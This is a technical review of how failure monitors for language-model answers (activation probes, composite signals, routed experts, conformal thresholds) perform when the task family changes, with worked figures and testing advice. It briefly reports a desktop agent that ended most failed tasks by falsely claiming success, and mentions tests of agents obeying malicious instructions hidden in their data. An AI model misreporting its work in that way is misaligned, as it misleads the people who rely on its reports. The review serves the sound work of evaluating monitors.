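$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-m)\,\pi}{(1-m)\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The monitor in the earlier example misses 20% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes. Its precision falls from 89% to 30% when the share of failures drops from 50% to 5%.

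Failure rates can differ widely between tasks that look related. For Llama 3 8B, Dubanowska and colleagues report failure rates on RAGTruth of 88% in data-to-text writing, 52% in question answering and 22% in summarising. A monitor with the same false positive and false negative rates on all three tasks would have a precision of 98%, 90% and 69% respectively. The drop would come entirely from the lower failure rates, but a developer who saw only the precision figures might conclude that the monitor had trouble understanding summaries.

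A change in the failure rate also makes risk scores misleading. Suppose a monitor is well calibrated on a task where half the answers fail, and it gives an answer a risk of 0.80, or odds of failure of 4 to 1. On a task where 5% fail, the odds before looking at the answer are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence gives odds of 4 to 19, or a risk of about 0.17.

This correction needs only an estimate of the new failure rate, which a few hundred labelled answers can provide. It does not help with the AUROC losses that Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. measured when monitors moved between facts and arithmetic.

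## Do combined or specialised monitors hold up better on new tasks?

A monitor trained on many datasets usually does better on a new dataset than one trained on a single dataset, but worse than one trained on the new dataset. Specialised monitors work only if each answer goes to the right one, and a new task family may not have one. The steadiest gains come from averaging two signals that need no training. Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions with short answers, and very little covers instruction following.

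### Four designs

Suppose a developer has labelled failures from several tasks, and users then start making a kind of request unlike any of those tasks. The developer could have built the monitor in any of four ways.

| Design | What goes in | How the scores combine | What happens on an unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled monitor | Labelled answers from all known tasks, mixed together | One set of weights gives one score | The same weights apply, whether or not they suit the task |
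| Composite monitor | Several signals for each answer, such as token probability and self-consistency | An average, a product or fitted weights | It works if some of the signals still indicate risk and the others don't drown them out |
| Specialised monitors, "flag if any flags" | One monitor for each family or way of failing, each with its own threshold | One flag is enough | False alarms add up, and an old monitor catches new failures only by luck |
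| Specialised monitors behind a router | The same monitors and a router | The router picks one monitor or weights them all | The router has to choose among monitors built for other tasks |

The designs can overlap. A composite monitor whose weights come from several tasks at once is also a pooled monitor.

### Pooling dozens of datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues ran the largest of these pooling experiments in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). They sorted 49 datasets into 17 tasks and trained linear probes on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks. They then tested the probes on the eight datasets from the other three tasks, which were short factual questions, news summaries, and choosing how a story or sentence continues. The table gives the average accuracy on those eight datasets for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%.

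| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on TruthfulQA alone | 54% |
| Probability of the answer | 61% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 65% |
| Pooled probe, logistic regression | 69% |
| Pooled probe, difference between class averages | 70% |
| Whole model fine-tuned on the pooled data | 78% |
| Logistic probe that also trained on the eight test datasets | 79% |

The TruthfulQA probe had reached 82% on TruthfulQA, so it lost nearly all its advantage over guessing on other tasks. Training on pooled datasets recovered about half of that advantage. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, but ten labelled examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. A developer could therefore build such a probe from roughly 400 labelled answers, provided they came from 41 different datasets.

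The pooled probes' advantage over asking the model to assess itself varies by model. For Mistral 7B, which had no instruction tuning, the better pooled probe scored 77% and the model's self-assessment 59%. For Llama 2 13B, the scores were 74% and 73%.

*The Confidence Manifold* found larger gains with far fewer datasets. It used TruthfulQA, SciQ, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and FEVER (claims to check against known facts). One set of probes was trained on TruthfulQA alone, and another was trained on three of the four datasets and tested on the fourth. The table gives AUROCs averaged over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The last column comes from a slightly different set-up, in which each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset.

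| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three other datasets | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Mistral had the largest average gain, about 41 points. That gain is among the least certain, because Mistral's transfer scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Some of it also came from correcting a probe that had ranked answers backwards. The GPT-2 models gained at most 5 points. They are smaller than the others and lack instruction tuning, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

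*The Confidence Manifold* excludes HaluEval, a set of correct and deliberately false answers, from its averages because its questions have a different structure from those in the other datasets. On HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although probes trained on HaluEval itself were almost perfect. Excluding it is reasonable for studying facts, but a developer whose task changes has to deal with data that differs in this way.

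In the same study, transfer also improved without any new data when the TruthfulQA probe for Qwen2-7B was trained on only the five activation directions most closely related to correctness. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ, from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER. The full probe had probably learned many quirks of TruthfulQA because it had thousands of weights to fit.

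### Leaving out one dataset of seven

Azizian and colleagues got a much less hopeful result from their seven datasets. A probe trained on any six did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. They also cite work by CH-Wang and colleagues in which a detector trained on two tasks did not work on a third.

Training one monitor on several tasks did little harm to its performance on those tasks. A probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the dedicated probes. Rocchetti and Ferrara's general probe for instruction following also did modestly worse than specialist probes on constraints it had trained on. A combined monitor can therefore score well on any test drawn from its training tasks and still fail on a new task.

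Azizian and colleagues then added up the weights of separately trained probes, and the sum worked about as well as joint training on all seven datasets. They take this as evidence that the probes point in unrelated directions, since overlapping directions would interfere with one another, but partial overlap seems to fit the result better. If a dedicated probe has an AUROC of 0.92 and the noise is equal in all directions, adding seven equally long, unrelated directions would give about 0.70 on each task. If each pair of directions had a cosine of 0.4, the sum would give about 0.84. The actual sum fell only slightly short of the dedicated probes. Unrelated directions could still explain this if activations within a task hardly vary along the other tasks' directions.

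### Did the training data include a close relative?

A dataset can be new to a monitor even when the monitor has trained on similar data. Liu and colleagues tested on short answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Their training data included versions of both datasets in which GPT-4 had rewritten the short answers as full sentences. On these two datasets, the pooled logistic probe came within about 3 points of the probe that had also trained on the test datasets. The pooled probe's training data included no summaries, and it fell short by 26 points on XSum and 15 on CNN/DailyMail, the two news summary datasets.

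This pattern would be expected if much of the pooled probe's performance came from training on related datasets, but the summary data is also flawed. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries, while the true ones came with the datasets. A probe trained on them could learn to recognise GPT-4's style, which would inflate the score that the pooled probe had to match. The fine-tuned model reached 99% on CNN/DailyMail after training on it, which is suspiciously high for spotting factual errors.

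In *The Confidence Manifold*, every dataset in the averages tests factual or everyday knowledge, so each one always had relatives in the training set.

Similar datasets in the training pool don't fully explain how well pooled probes do on a left-out dataset, though. When Azizian and colleagues left out GSM8K, they kept the simpler arithmetic set SVAMP. When they left out TriviaQA, they kept Natural Questions and SimpleQA, and probes trained on those two sets alone work on TriviaQA. The pooled probes still lost substantial performance in both cases.

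The results more likely differ because the wrong answers came from different sources. Both studies with encouraging results gave the model prepared answers to read, some right and some wrong. The researchers chose which questions got a wrong answer, so a question's difficulty had little to do with its label. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, which are wrong more often on hard questions and on some datasets than others. A probe trained on such answers from several datasets can score well by recognising the dataset, much as a detector on RAGTruth can by recognising the task. That shortcut fails on a dataset that wasn't in the training mixture. A developer who monitors a model's own answers faces the same problem.

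The studies also use different baselines. Those with favourable results for pooling compare the pooled probe with one trained on TruthfulQA, whose focus on misconceptions makes it a poor source for a general monitor. Pooling might have shown a smaller gain over a probe trained on ordinary trivia. The study with the unfavourable result compares the pooled probe with one trained on the target task. For Llama-3.2-3B, the pooled probe scores 0.80, which is well above the first baseline's 0.65 but clearly below the second's 0.90, so the same result can count for or against pooling depending on the baseline.

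None of the three experiments removed a whole family, such as all arithmetic, and then tested on it.

### Experts and a router

If one set of weights can't serve every task, several specialised monitors might. A router can pick one of them for each answer, or it can give every monitor a weight and average their risk scores:

$$\text{risk}(h) = \sum_k g_k(h)\, r_k(h), \qquad g_k(h) = \frac{e^{a_k(h)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(h)}}$$

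Here $h$ stands for the activations, $r_k$ for the risk score from monitor $k$, and $a_k$ for the router's estimate of how well the input matches that monitor. The weights $g_k$ sum to one.

Azizian and colleagues trained a mixture of 16 experts, each a small two-layer network. The router and the experts trained together on six datasets, and the researchers did not assign experts to particular tasks in advance. On the seventh dataset, the mixture did no better than a single linear probe trained on the same six, and worse than a linear probe trained on the seventh. It did no better even when the researchers used the seventh dataset to choose the training settings, which a developer facing a new task could not do.

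Another of their experiments suggests that a better router would not have helped much. They took the probes from the six other datasets and used labelled answers from the target to look for the best weighted sum of them. The sum still did worse than a probe trained directly on the target. Using just one of the six probes for the whole task is the same as giving it a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so even a router that picked the best of them would probably have done worse than the directly trained probe.

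Routing is easy for known tasks because each task's activations form a separate cluster. The router's training data is also easy to label, because each input belongs with the monitor for its task. A trivia question, for example, belongs with the trivia monitor.

No such label exists for a new family. If the monitors cover trivia and arithmetic, neither is correct for a request to write without commas. To find out which does less badly, a developer would need labelled failures from the new family, and could use those to build a monitor for that family instead.

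The formula also hides the fact that an input fits none of the families. Suppose a router covers three families, and an unfamiliar input matches all of them poorly, with scores of −3, −5 and −6. The weights are 84%, 11% and 4%, so most of the weight goes to a monitor that doesn't fit. A developer can add a rule that rejects inputs with low scores for every family and sends them to a person or to a signal that needs no training. This would reveal that the task is new, but the developer would still lack a monitor for it.

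Some requests also belong to two families. Qi and colleagues, for example, use mathematical problems whose answers must include certain keywords. An answer can get the calculation, the keywords or both wrong. If a router picks only the mathematics monitor, that monitor will miss an omitted keyword.

### Flag if any flags

Running every specialised monitor on every answer avoids the choice. The cost is more false alarms. Suppose three monitors each wrongly flag 5% of correct answers, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a correct answer is

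$$1 - 0.95^3 = 0.143$$

Now take a failure that the trivia monitor catches 70% of the time and the other two flag only by accident, 5% of the time each. The chance that at least one flags it is

$$1 - 0.30 \times 0.95^2 = 0.729$$

The two extra monitors nearly triple the false alarm rate, from 5% to 14.3%, but raise the share of failures caught only from 70% to 73%. The table extends the example, and its third row assumes that the risk scores follow bell curves of equal width.

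| Situation | Failures caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known family, perfect router | 70% | 5% |
| Known family, any of three | 73% | 14% |
| Known family, any of three, with stricter thresholds | 54% | 5% |
| New family that no monitor fits, any of three | 14% | 14% |
| New family that no monitor fits, router | 5% | 5% |

Stricter thresholds allow each monitor to wrongly flag only 1.7% of correct answers, so the trivia monitor misses many failures it used to catch. On a new task family that none of the monitors fits, both designs do no better than flagging at random.

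The difference matters more when failures are rare. If 100 of 2,000 answers are failures of the kind the trivia monitor detects, that monitor alone raises 165 flags, 70 of them justified. All three monitors together raise about 344 flags, 73 of them justified.

Monitors are rarely independent in practice. If all three react to long answers, many of their false alarms will fall on the same answers, so the combined false-alarm rate will be below 14.3%. But they will also tend to miss the same failures.

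A worse problem is that false-alarm rates don't stay at 5% when the task changes. The pooled probes of Azizian and colleagues wrongly flagged an average of 48% of correct answers on a dataset they had not seen. If one of the three monitors has that false-alarm rate on a new task, the group will wrongly flag at least 48% of correct answers, and about 53% if the other two stay at 5%.

The "flag if any monitor flags" rule does work well for exact checks. A short program that looks for forbidden commas raises almost no false alarms, so a developer can safely add it to any group of monitors. It also needs no separate router, because it runs only when the request bans commas. The rule is therefore a sensible way to add instruction checkers to a risk score for facts or mathematics, but a poor way to combine several uncertain probes.

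Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest a related rule for high-risk uses, which takes the larger of two risk scores instead of combining them. The rule works only if the scores share a scale. One score is the negative log probability of the answer, and the other is the average disagreement between samples, which can't exceed 1. A 150-token solution with a probability of 0.99 per token has a negative log probability of about 1.5, so without rescaling, disagreement would never affect its score.

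### Multiplying or averaging signals

The composite that Hobelsberger and colleagues tested, CoCoA, multiplies these two quantities:

$$\text{risk}(s) = -\log P(s \mid x) \;\times\; \text{average disagreement of } s \text{ with ten other samples}$$

Compared with answer probability alone, the composite raised the AUROC by 0.014 on BoolQ and 0.008 on SQuAD, both reading tasks, and made no difference on TriviaQA. It lowered the AUROC by 0.052 on GSM8K, the task that differed most from the others. Calibration improved on every dataset except TriviaQA. The composite required ten extra samples per question.

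Multiplication may be part of the reason, because one factor near zero makes the whole product small. If a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, the disagreement is close to zero, and so is the risk score, however improbable the answer was. Disagreement is also harder to measure on GSM8K. CoCoA uses a language model to judge whether one answer implies another, but two correct solutions can use different steps, while a right and a wrong one can share nearly every sentence.

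The same threshold also gave different results on different tasks, even though Hobelsberger and colleagues had rescaled the scores separately for each dataset. When they accepted only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8, they kept 72% of the answers on SQuAD but only 33% on BoolQ. Among the accepted answers, 4% were wrong on SQuAD and 13% on TriviaQA.

Del and colleagues had more success with a plain average of self-consistency and stated confidence. The table shows the AUROC averaged over their three reasoning models.

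| Subject | Stated confidence, 2 samples | Self-consistency, 2 samples | Average of both, 2 samples | Average of both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

The headline gains of 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in the other subjects compare two samples with one. When both methods use two samples, the average beats stated confidence by 0.108 in mathematics and by about 0.045 elsewhere. Without the small AIME set, the gain in mathematics is only 0.051.

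On each of the 17 sets of questions, the average of the two signals beat the better signal for that set by 0.03 to 0.07, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance which signal suits a task. The weights hardly matter either, so there is little risk of tuning them to one task and having them fail on another.

The formula partly explains this. With two samples, self-consistency is 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they don't. If $c$ is the stated confidence, the average of the two scores is $0.5 + 0.5c$ when the samples agree and $0.25 + 0.5c$ when they don't. An answer whose samples agree therefore ranks above one whose samples disagree unless its stated confidence is more than 0.5 lower, which must be rare when models are nearly always confident. The ranking thus depends mainly on agreement and then on stated confidence, and a moderate change in the weights leaves it mostly intact.

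Combining signals helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* averaged several classifiers that read the same activations and got an AUROC of 0.764, slightly below the best single classifier's 0.773. Tan and colleagues gained much more by adding a probe on a second model, which provides new information.

Averaging the two signals doesn't help with errors that both miss, such as a wrong answer that a model repeats with confidence. It also has no obvious use in instruction following.

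### Two agents that fail differently

Another weakness of a composite with fitted weights is that the best weights depend on how the model fails. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that operate a desktop computer. Its 361 tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and images, are very different from trivia or word problems, but it compares two agents on the same tasks with the same monitoring code.

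The main agent, built on Qwen 3.7 Plus, failed 71 tasks and ended 64 of those by claiming success. Its failed runs mostly looked orderly but took more effort than successful ones. The second agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is much weaker and tended to repeat itself. Returning to the same screen predicted its failures with an AUROC of 0.77, and repeating an action predicted them with an AUROC of 0.75. These repetition signals were not among the best predictors for the main agent.

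For the main agent, Kumar and colleagues combined eight signals, including the number of tokens written, phrases such as "going in circles", and unexpected changes on the screen. The composite scored 0.828, which was not statistically significantly different from the 0.802 for the token count alone. The composite had a clearer advantage as an alarm during a run. With at most 20% false alarms allowed, it caught 56% of failures, compared with 38% for an alarm based on tokens.

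The composite didn't repeat its success when refitted to the second agent. A version that used only the length of the run scored 0.784, and adding the other kinds of signal lowered this to 0.768. That gap is well within the margin of error, and there were only 113 successful runs from which to learn the agent's normal behaviour, but the extra signals still gave no benefit. The token count alone scored 0.818. It was the simplest signal, and the one that worked about equally well on both agents, even though they failed in different ways.

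Using the monitor without refitting reduced performance more. When a stronger model took over the main agent's planning, the AUROC fell to 0.717, and the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled. The tasks came from the same benchmark, so changing the agent was enough to disrupt both the ranking and the scale of the monitor's scores.

The main agent's failures also differed between kinds of software. With false alarms limited to at most 10%, the monitor caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several programs, but only 22% in the web browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. The missed failures were mostly short, quiet runs that ended with the agent confidently and falsely claiming success. No choice of weights on these signals would help much with such runs. Kumar and colleagues recommend separately checking the agent's claim when it reports that it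 has finished, which would be a specialised monitor for one type of failure.

### Splitting confidence in two

Specialisation can also happen within a single model. *Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) trained language models to state well-calibrated confidence. It found that training on reasoning tasks carried over to other reasoning tasks, and training on tasks that involve retrieving or copying information carried over to similar tasks. But training on one of these families made both calibration and answers worse on the other.

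The study then split the single confidence into two parts, one for uncertainty about the reasoning and one for uncertainty about where the evidence is. With this change, ordinary fine-tuning on examples was enough to restore generalisation between the families.

To see why this could work, suppose a model has to find two sales figures in a report and add them. It has a 90% chance of finding the right figures and a 95% chance of adding them correctly, so its chance of a correct answer is about 86%. If the task is only to copy one figure, success depends almost entirely on finding it. If the question supplies both numbers, success depends on the addition. There is no reason to expect a single confidence estimate learned from copying to track errors in addition, but two separate estimates can each keep their meaning when the task changes, without a router to decide which family the question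 belongs to.

The split also doesn't cover all three task families here. Finding evidence in a supplied text is different from recalling a fact from memory, and neither kind of uncertainty covers forgetting a word limit. A developer could add a third part for instructions, but only after learning that this kind of failure exists. None of these studies compared composite and specialised monitors on facts, mathematics and instruction following together, so anyone choosing between them for that mixture still has to rely on results from other tasks.

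## How should a monitor be tested for a change of task?

The most direct test is to build a monitor without any data from one task family and then use it on that family. The developer should score each task separately, report backward rankings without reversing them, and check whether a simple measure such as answer length does equally well. The developer should also test the threshold separately, because the usual guarantees for thresholds assume that the kind of task stays the same. Tests on known families can't show how a monitor will do on a new one, so the developer still has to label some answers from the new family.

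### Leaving a family out

Before scoring any monitor, the developer lists the task families and assigns each dataset to one according to the skill it requires, so that the scores can't influence the grouping. For example, a developer who has seen trivia probes do poorly on biology questions may decide that biology is a separate family, and the probes will then seem to transfer very well within the recall family. Prompts that need two skills, such as mathematical problems with required keywords, should form their own group, because they would otherwise bring data from the left-out family into the training set.

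The developer then leaves out each family in turn and trains a monitor on the others. With the three families here, one monitor trains on facts and mathematics and is tested on instructions, and two more monitors cover the other combinations. Leaving out mathematics means removing GSM8K, MATH and SVAMP from the training data. If only GSM8K is removed, the monitor still trains on arithmetic, as happened in the pooling experiments. Repeated answers to one question should also stay together, either all in training or all in testing.

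Testers must choose the layer, the token position and any other settings using only the training families, even for detectors that need no labels. Dubanowska and colleagues ran the detector ReDeEP on Dolly, a set of answers based on supplied documents. Its AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly, but 0.50, no better than guessing, with settings tuned on another dataset, RAGTruth.

A developer can choose settings by repeating the test within the training data. They can train the monitor on facts and check it on mathematics, then swap the two, and keep the layer with the best average score. A random split of the training data is a worse way to choose, because a monitor can do well on it by recognising the task. The token position also has to exist in every task family, and the exact answer token doesn't, so the last token of the response is a safer choice.

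Finally, the developer reports the result for every pair of training and test tasks, because an average can hide a poor result. Dubanowska and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama 2 7B on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. This table shows the probes' AUROC.

| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on data to text | Tested on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
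| Data to text | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The six transfers average 0.52, but the data-to-text probe may rank summaries slightly worse than chance, or it may be at chance. With about 150 test responses per task, the standard error is roughly 0.05, so a table like this needs error bars.

### Which baselines to include

Each baseline should go through the same test as the monitor, with the same families left out.

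| Baseline | What it means if the monitor does no better |
|---|---|
| Output probability signal | The developer can use token probabilities and skip the training |
| Answer length | The monitor may be measuring little besides length |
| Classifier that reads only the text | The activations add nothing useful to the words |
| Probe on another model | The signal probably concerns the question, not this model's handling of it |

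Length is an easy baseline to overlook. In one test on failed mathematical solutions, Subhnil and colleagues found that two kinds of probe scored below a simple length rule in all 20 runs.

A text-only classifier can be simple, such as one that counts words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used three such classifiers, based on single words, short word sequences and sentence embeddings. Its probes predicted what kind of capability a request calls for, not whether an answer is wrong, but the design would suit failure monitors too. The paper included 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. On these, the Llama 3.1 8B probes got all three parts of the label right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. A comparable set for trivia might contain obscure-sounding questions that the model answers correctly and familiar-sounding ones that it gets wrong.

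The second model can even be an embedding model, which only turns text into lists of numbers. Ashuach and colleagues tested one, and on the full mathematical test sets, probes on it did as well as probes on the model whose answers they were predicting. On factual questions, probes on the answering model had a small advantage.

A stronger second model can also beat a monitor because it is better at the task. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did when the models could see the answers, but the two did about equally well when they couldn't. Developers should run this comparison both with and without the answers, because the version with answers also measures how many of the questions the second model can solve.

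### Why each task needs its own score

Suppose a model gets 90 answers right and 10 wrong on one task, and 30 right and 70 wrong on a harder one. A monitor gives every answer on the easier task a risk of 0.1 and every answer on the harder task a risk of 0.7, so its scores distinguish the two tasks but not right answers from wrong ones within either task.

There are 80 failures and 120 successes, which make 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 of them, the failure comes from the harder task and the success from the easier one, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In 300 pairs it is the other way round. The remaining 3,000 pairs come from within one task, where the scores tie and count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore

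$$\frac{6{,}300 + 0.5 \times 3{,}000}{9{,}600} = 0.81$$

Within each task, it is exactly 0.50. In general, if $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $w$ is 0.31 and the AUROC between tasks is 0.95. With more tasks, $w$ shrinks, and the pooled score depends less on whether the monitor can separate right from wrong answers to the same kind of question.

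Pooled scores have some use. If people can check only some of the answers, it makes sense to send them all those from the harder task. But a developer can identify the harder task by counting failures per task, without a monitor.

The same issue arises within a single dataset, because some questions are harder than others. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, scored 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions without reading any of them. Each solution's score was the success rate of the model's other attempts at that problem, of which there was usually only one. The AUROC was 0.87, as high as many published results for probes.

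Bulut then reconstructed a published probe that reads only the first four tokens of a solution, using 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 MATH problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 when solutions to different problems were pooled. When Bulut compared only solutions to the same problem, on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions, the AUROC was 0.50, which is chance, because the probe had learned to recognise hard problems.

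Activations may still contain information about a particular attempt. A probe that Bulut trained for such comparisons reached 0.56 after 32 tokens, though most of the signal came from three problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also tested activations from early in the reasoning. When the test compared answers to different questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

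### Difficult tasks and failing runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to AI agents, most of which were fixing software. In its datasets, an agent attempts each task several times. In one example, an agent solved one task in nine of ten runs and another in only one of ten. A predictor that gives each run its task's failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 on these 20 runs, although it can't tell which runs of either task will fail.

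The table shows their results on 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models. The within-task scores compare only runs of the same task by the same model.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the task, without seeing the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Classifier after 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Classifier after 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Classifier after 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
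| Classifier after 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

More than 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled score come from different tasks or different models in the datasets where this share is reported, so the pooled score gives almost no information about individual runs. Probes on activations did no better early on, with an average within-task AUROC of 0.51 for each of two open models. For one of these models, a baseline using three measures of length beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09 in pooled AUROC but was also at chance within tasks.

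The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents. Among 17 models in another dataset, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. A monitor that passes this test on a weak model may therefore fail it on a stronger one.

The distinction also affects what a developer can do with the score. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks the agents solved. Agents solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks when an early monitor stopped runs than when tasks were chosen by their expected success rate. They estimate that adding a monitor would help only if its AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93, while the early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds apply to saving tokens on one dataset. A monitor that sends doubtful answers to a person could be useful at a lower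 AUROC.

They also found a leak that can affect any monitor that reads unfinished answers. One published method checks a run after 25% of its length, which nobody can know until the run ends. The method scored 0.63 at that point, but 0.57 when it checked at a fixed turn about as far into the run. A test on mathematical solutions should likewise stop at a fixed number of tokens, not a quarter of the way through.

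### Why a backward ranking is not a success

When an AUROC is below 0.5, Orgad and colleagues subtract it from 1. This makes some sense for their purpose, because if a probe ranks answers on a new task almost perfectly backwards, the two tasks share a direction in the activations.

For a monitor in use, a reversal is worse than no signal. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.30 on a new family, which this rule turns into 0.70. The developer sets the threshold so that the probe flags 20% of correct answers. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.70 would catch 46% of failures. The reversed probe catches 6%, fewer than the 20% that random flagging would catch.

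The developer can fix the probe by reversing its scores, but only after seeing labelled answers from the new family. With 25 failures and 25 successes, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.08, so an AUROC of 0.30 would be fairly clear evidence that the scores are reversed, but 0.45 would not. Once the developer has used those labels, the test no longer measures transfer without refitting. Test reports should therefore give the unadjusted AUROC, even when it is below 0.5.

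### How conformal calibration sets a threshold

Even a good ranking needs a threshold. Split conformal calibration is a common way to choose one, and it comes with a guarantee. The developer sets aside some labelled answers that the monitor did not train on, takes the failures among them, and sorts their risk scores from lowest to highest. With $n$ failures and a maximum miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

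$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

With 99 failures and a 30% limit on missed failures, the threshold is the 30th lowest score. A new failure's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the old ones, so it has a 30% chance of falling below the threshold. This reasoning works for any monitor, though a poor one has to flag many correct answers to stay within the limit.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new failures carries no information. A new task family breaks this assumption because its failures may get systematically different scores. For example, if the old failures have an average risk score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold for a 30% miss rate is about 1.48. If failures in the new family average 1 with the same spread, the monitor misses 68% of them. Calibrating on more old answers would not help,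 because it would only measure the old distribution more precisely.

Azizian and colleagues trained their probes on six of seven datasets and tested them on the seventh, where they aimed for a miss rate of at most 30%. They use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the probe accepts as right, which is a missed failure in the terms used here. The false-alarm rate is one minus their recall.

| Threshold | Average miss rate | Miss rate in the worst fifth of cases | Average false-alarm rate |
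|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% or more | 48% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% or more | 44% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% or more | 76% |

Ordinary conformal calibration met the limit on average across the seven datasets, but not on every one, so a developer who faces a new task can't rely on the average.

The multi-task version assumes that tasks, as well as answers, are drawn from a common source, and it allows for variation between tasks. It kept misses low but accepted only 24% of correct answers. It was also calibrated on few distinct tasks. Azizian and colleagues split the calibration data at random into subtasks of 1,000 answers each, and several subtasks from one trivia set don't show how tasks differ. Even this version has no guarantee for a new family, such as instructions, because that family may not come from the same source as the others.

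### The CRC Monitor

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a related method, conformal risk control, to stop a model while it is still writing. A separate verifier model scores the solution after each step, with higher scores for steps that look right. The CRC Monitor raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below a fixed threshold. They usually limit false alarms instead of misses, so the threshold comes from correct solutions. With $n$ correct solutions and a limit of $\varepsilon$, they choose the highest threshold for which

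$$\frac{\text{false alarms} + 1}{n + 1} \le \varepsilon$$

With 99 correct solutions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may cause at most four false alarms. The calculation adds 1 to both counts, giving 5/100, to allow for the next solution also causing a false alarm. Counting false alarms per solution rather than per step matters because if each step of a ten-step solution had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of correct solutions would trigger one.

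The monitor was tested on MATH problems with Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. False alarms stayed within the limit on average for both models. With a limit near 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when it used a verifier trained for mathematics, but about half when it used Mistral's own token probabilities. Calibration controls how many false alarms a weak signal causes, but it doesn't make the signal better at distinguishing wrong solutions from correct ones.

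The CRC Monitor usually raised alarms earlier than a more complex monitor that fits a separate statistical model for each step, and it caught a similar share of wrong solutions. A developer can also calibrate the CRC Monitor on wrong solutions to limit misses, which isn't possible with the other monitor.

None of this tests a change of task. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the calibration data come from the same distribution as the data in use. They also monitored harmful conversations, but they used different verifiers and did not reuse a threshold from mathematics. A threshold set on MATH might flag nearly everything or nothing on trivia questions, where a mathematical verifier's scores may mean very little.

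The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can cause more false alarms than the limit allows. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates how many examples a stronger guarantee requires. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest risk score among $m$ correct answers, the chance that more than 5% of new correct answers exceed it is $0.95^m$, which drops below 5% only when $m$ reaches 59. By the same argument, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 5% of failures needs at least 59 failures, and this guarantee doesn't limit how many correct answers the monitor flags.

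Gao's tests on AI agents show that a threshold can produce more false alarms than intended. In a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in their data, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0%. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% false-alarm threshold. The test was small, and Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases, but a high AUROC evidently does not guarantee that a monitor works at a strict threshold.

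### What to do when a new task appears

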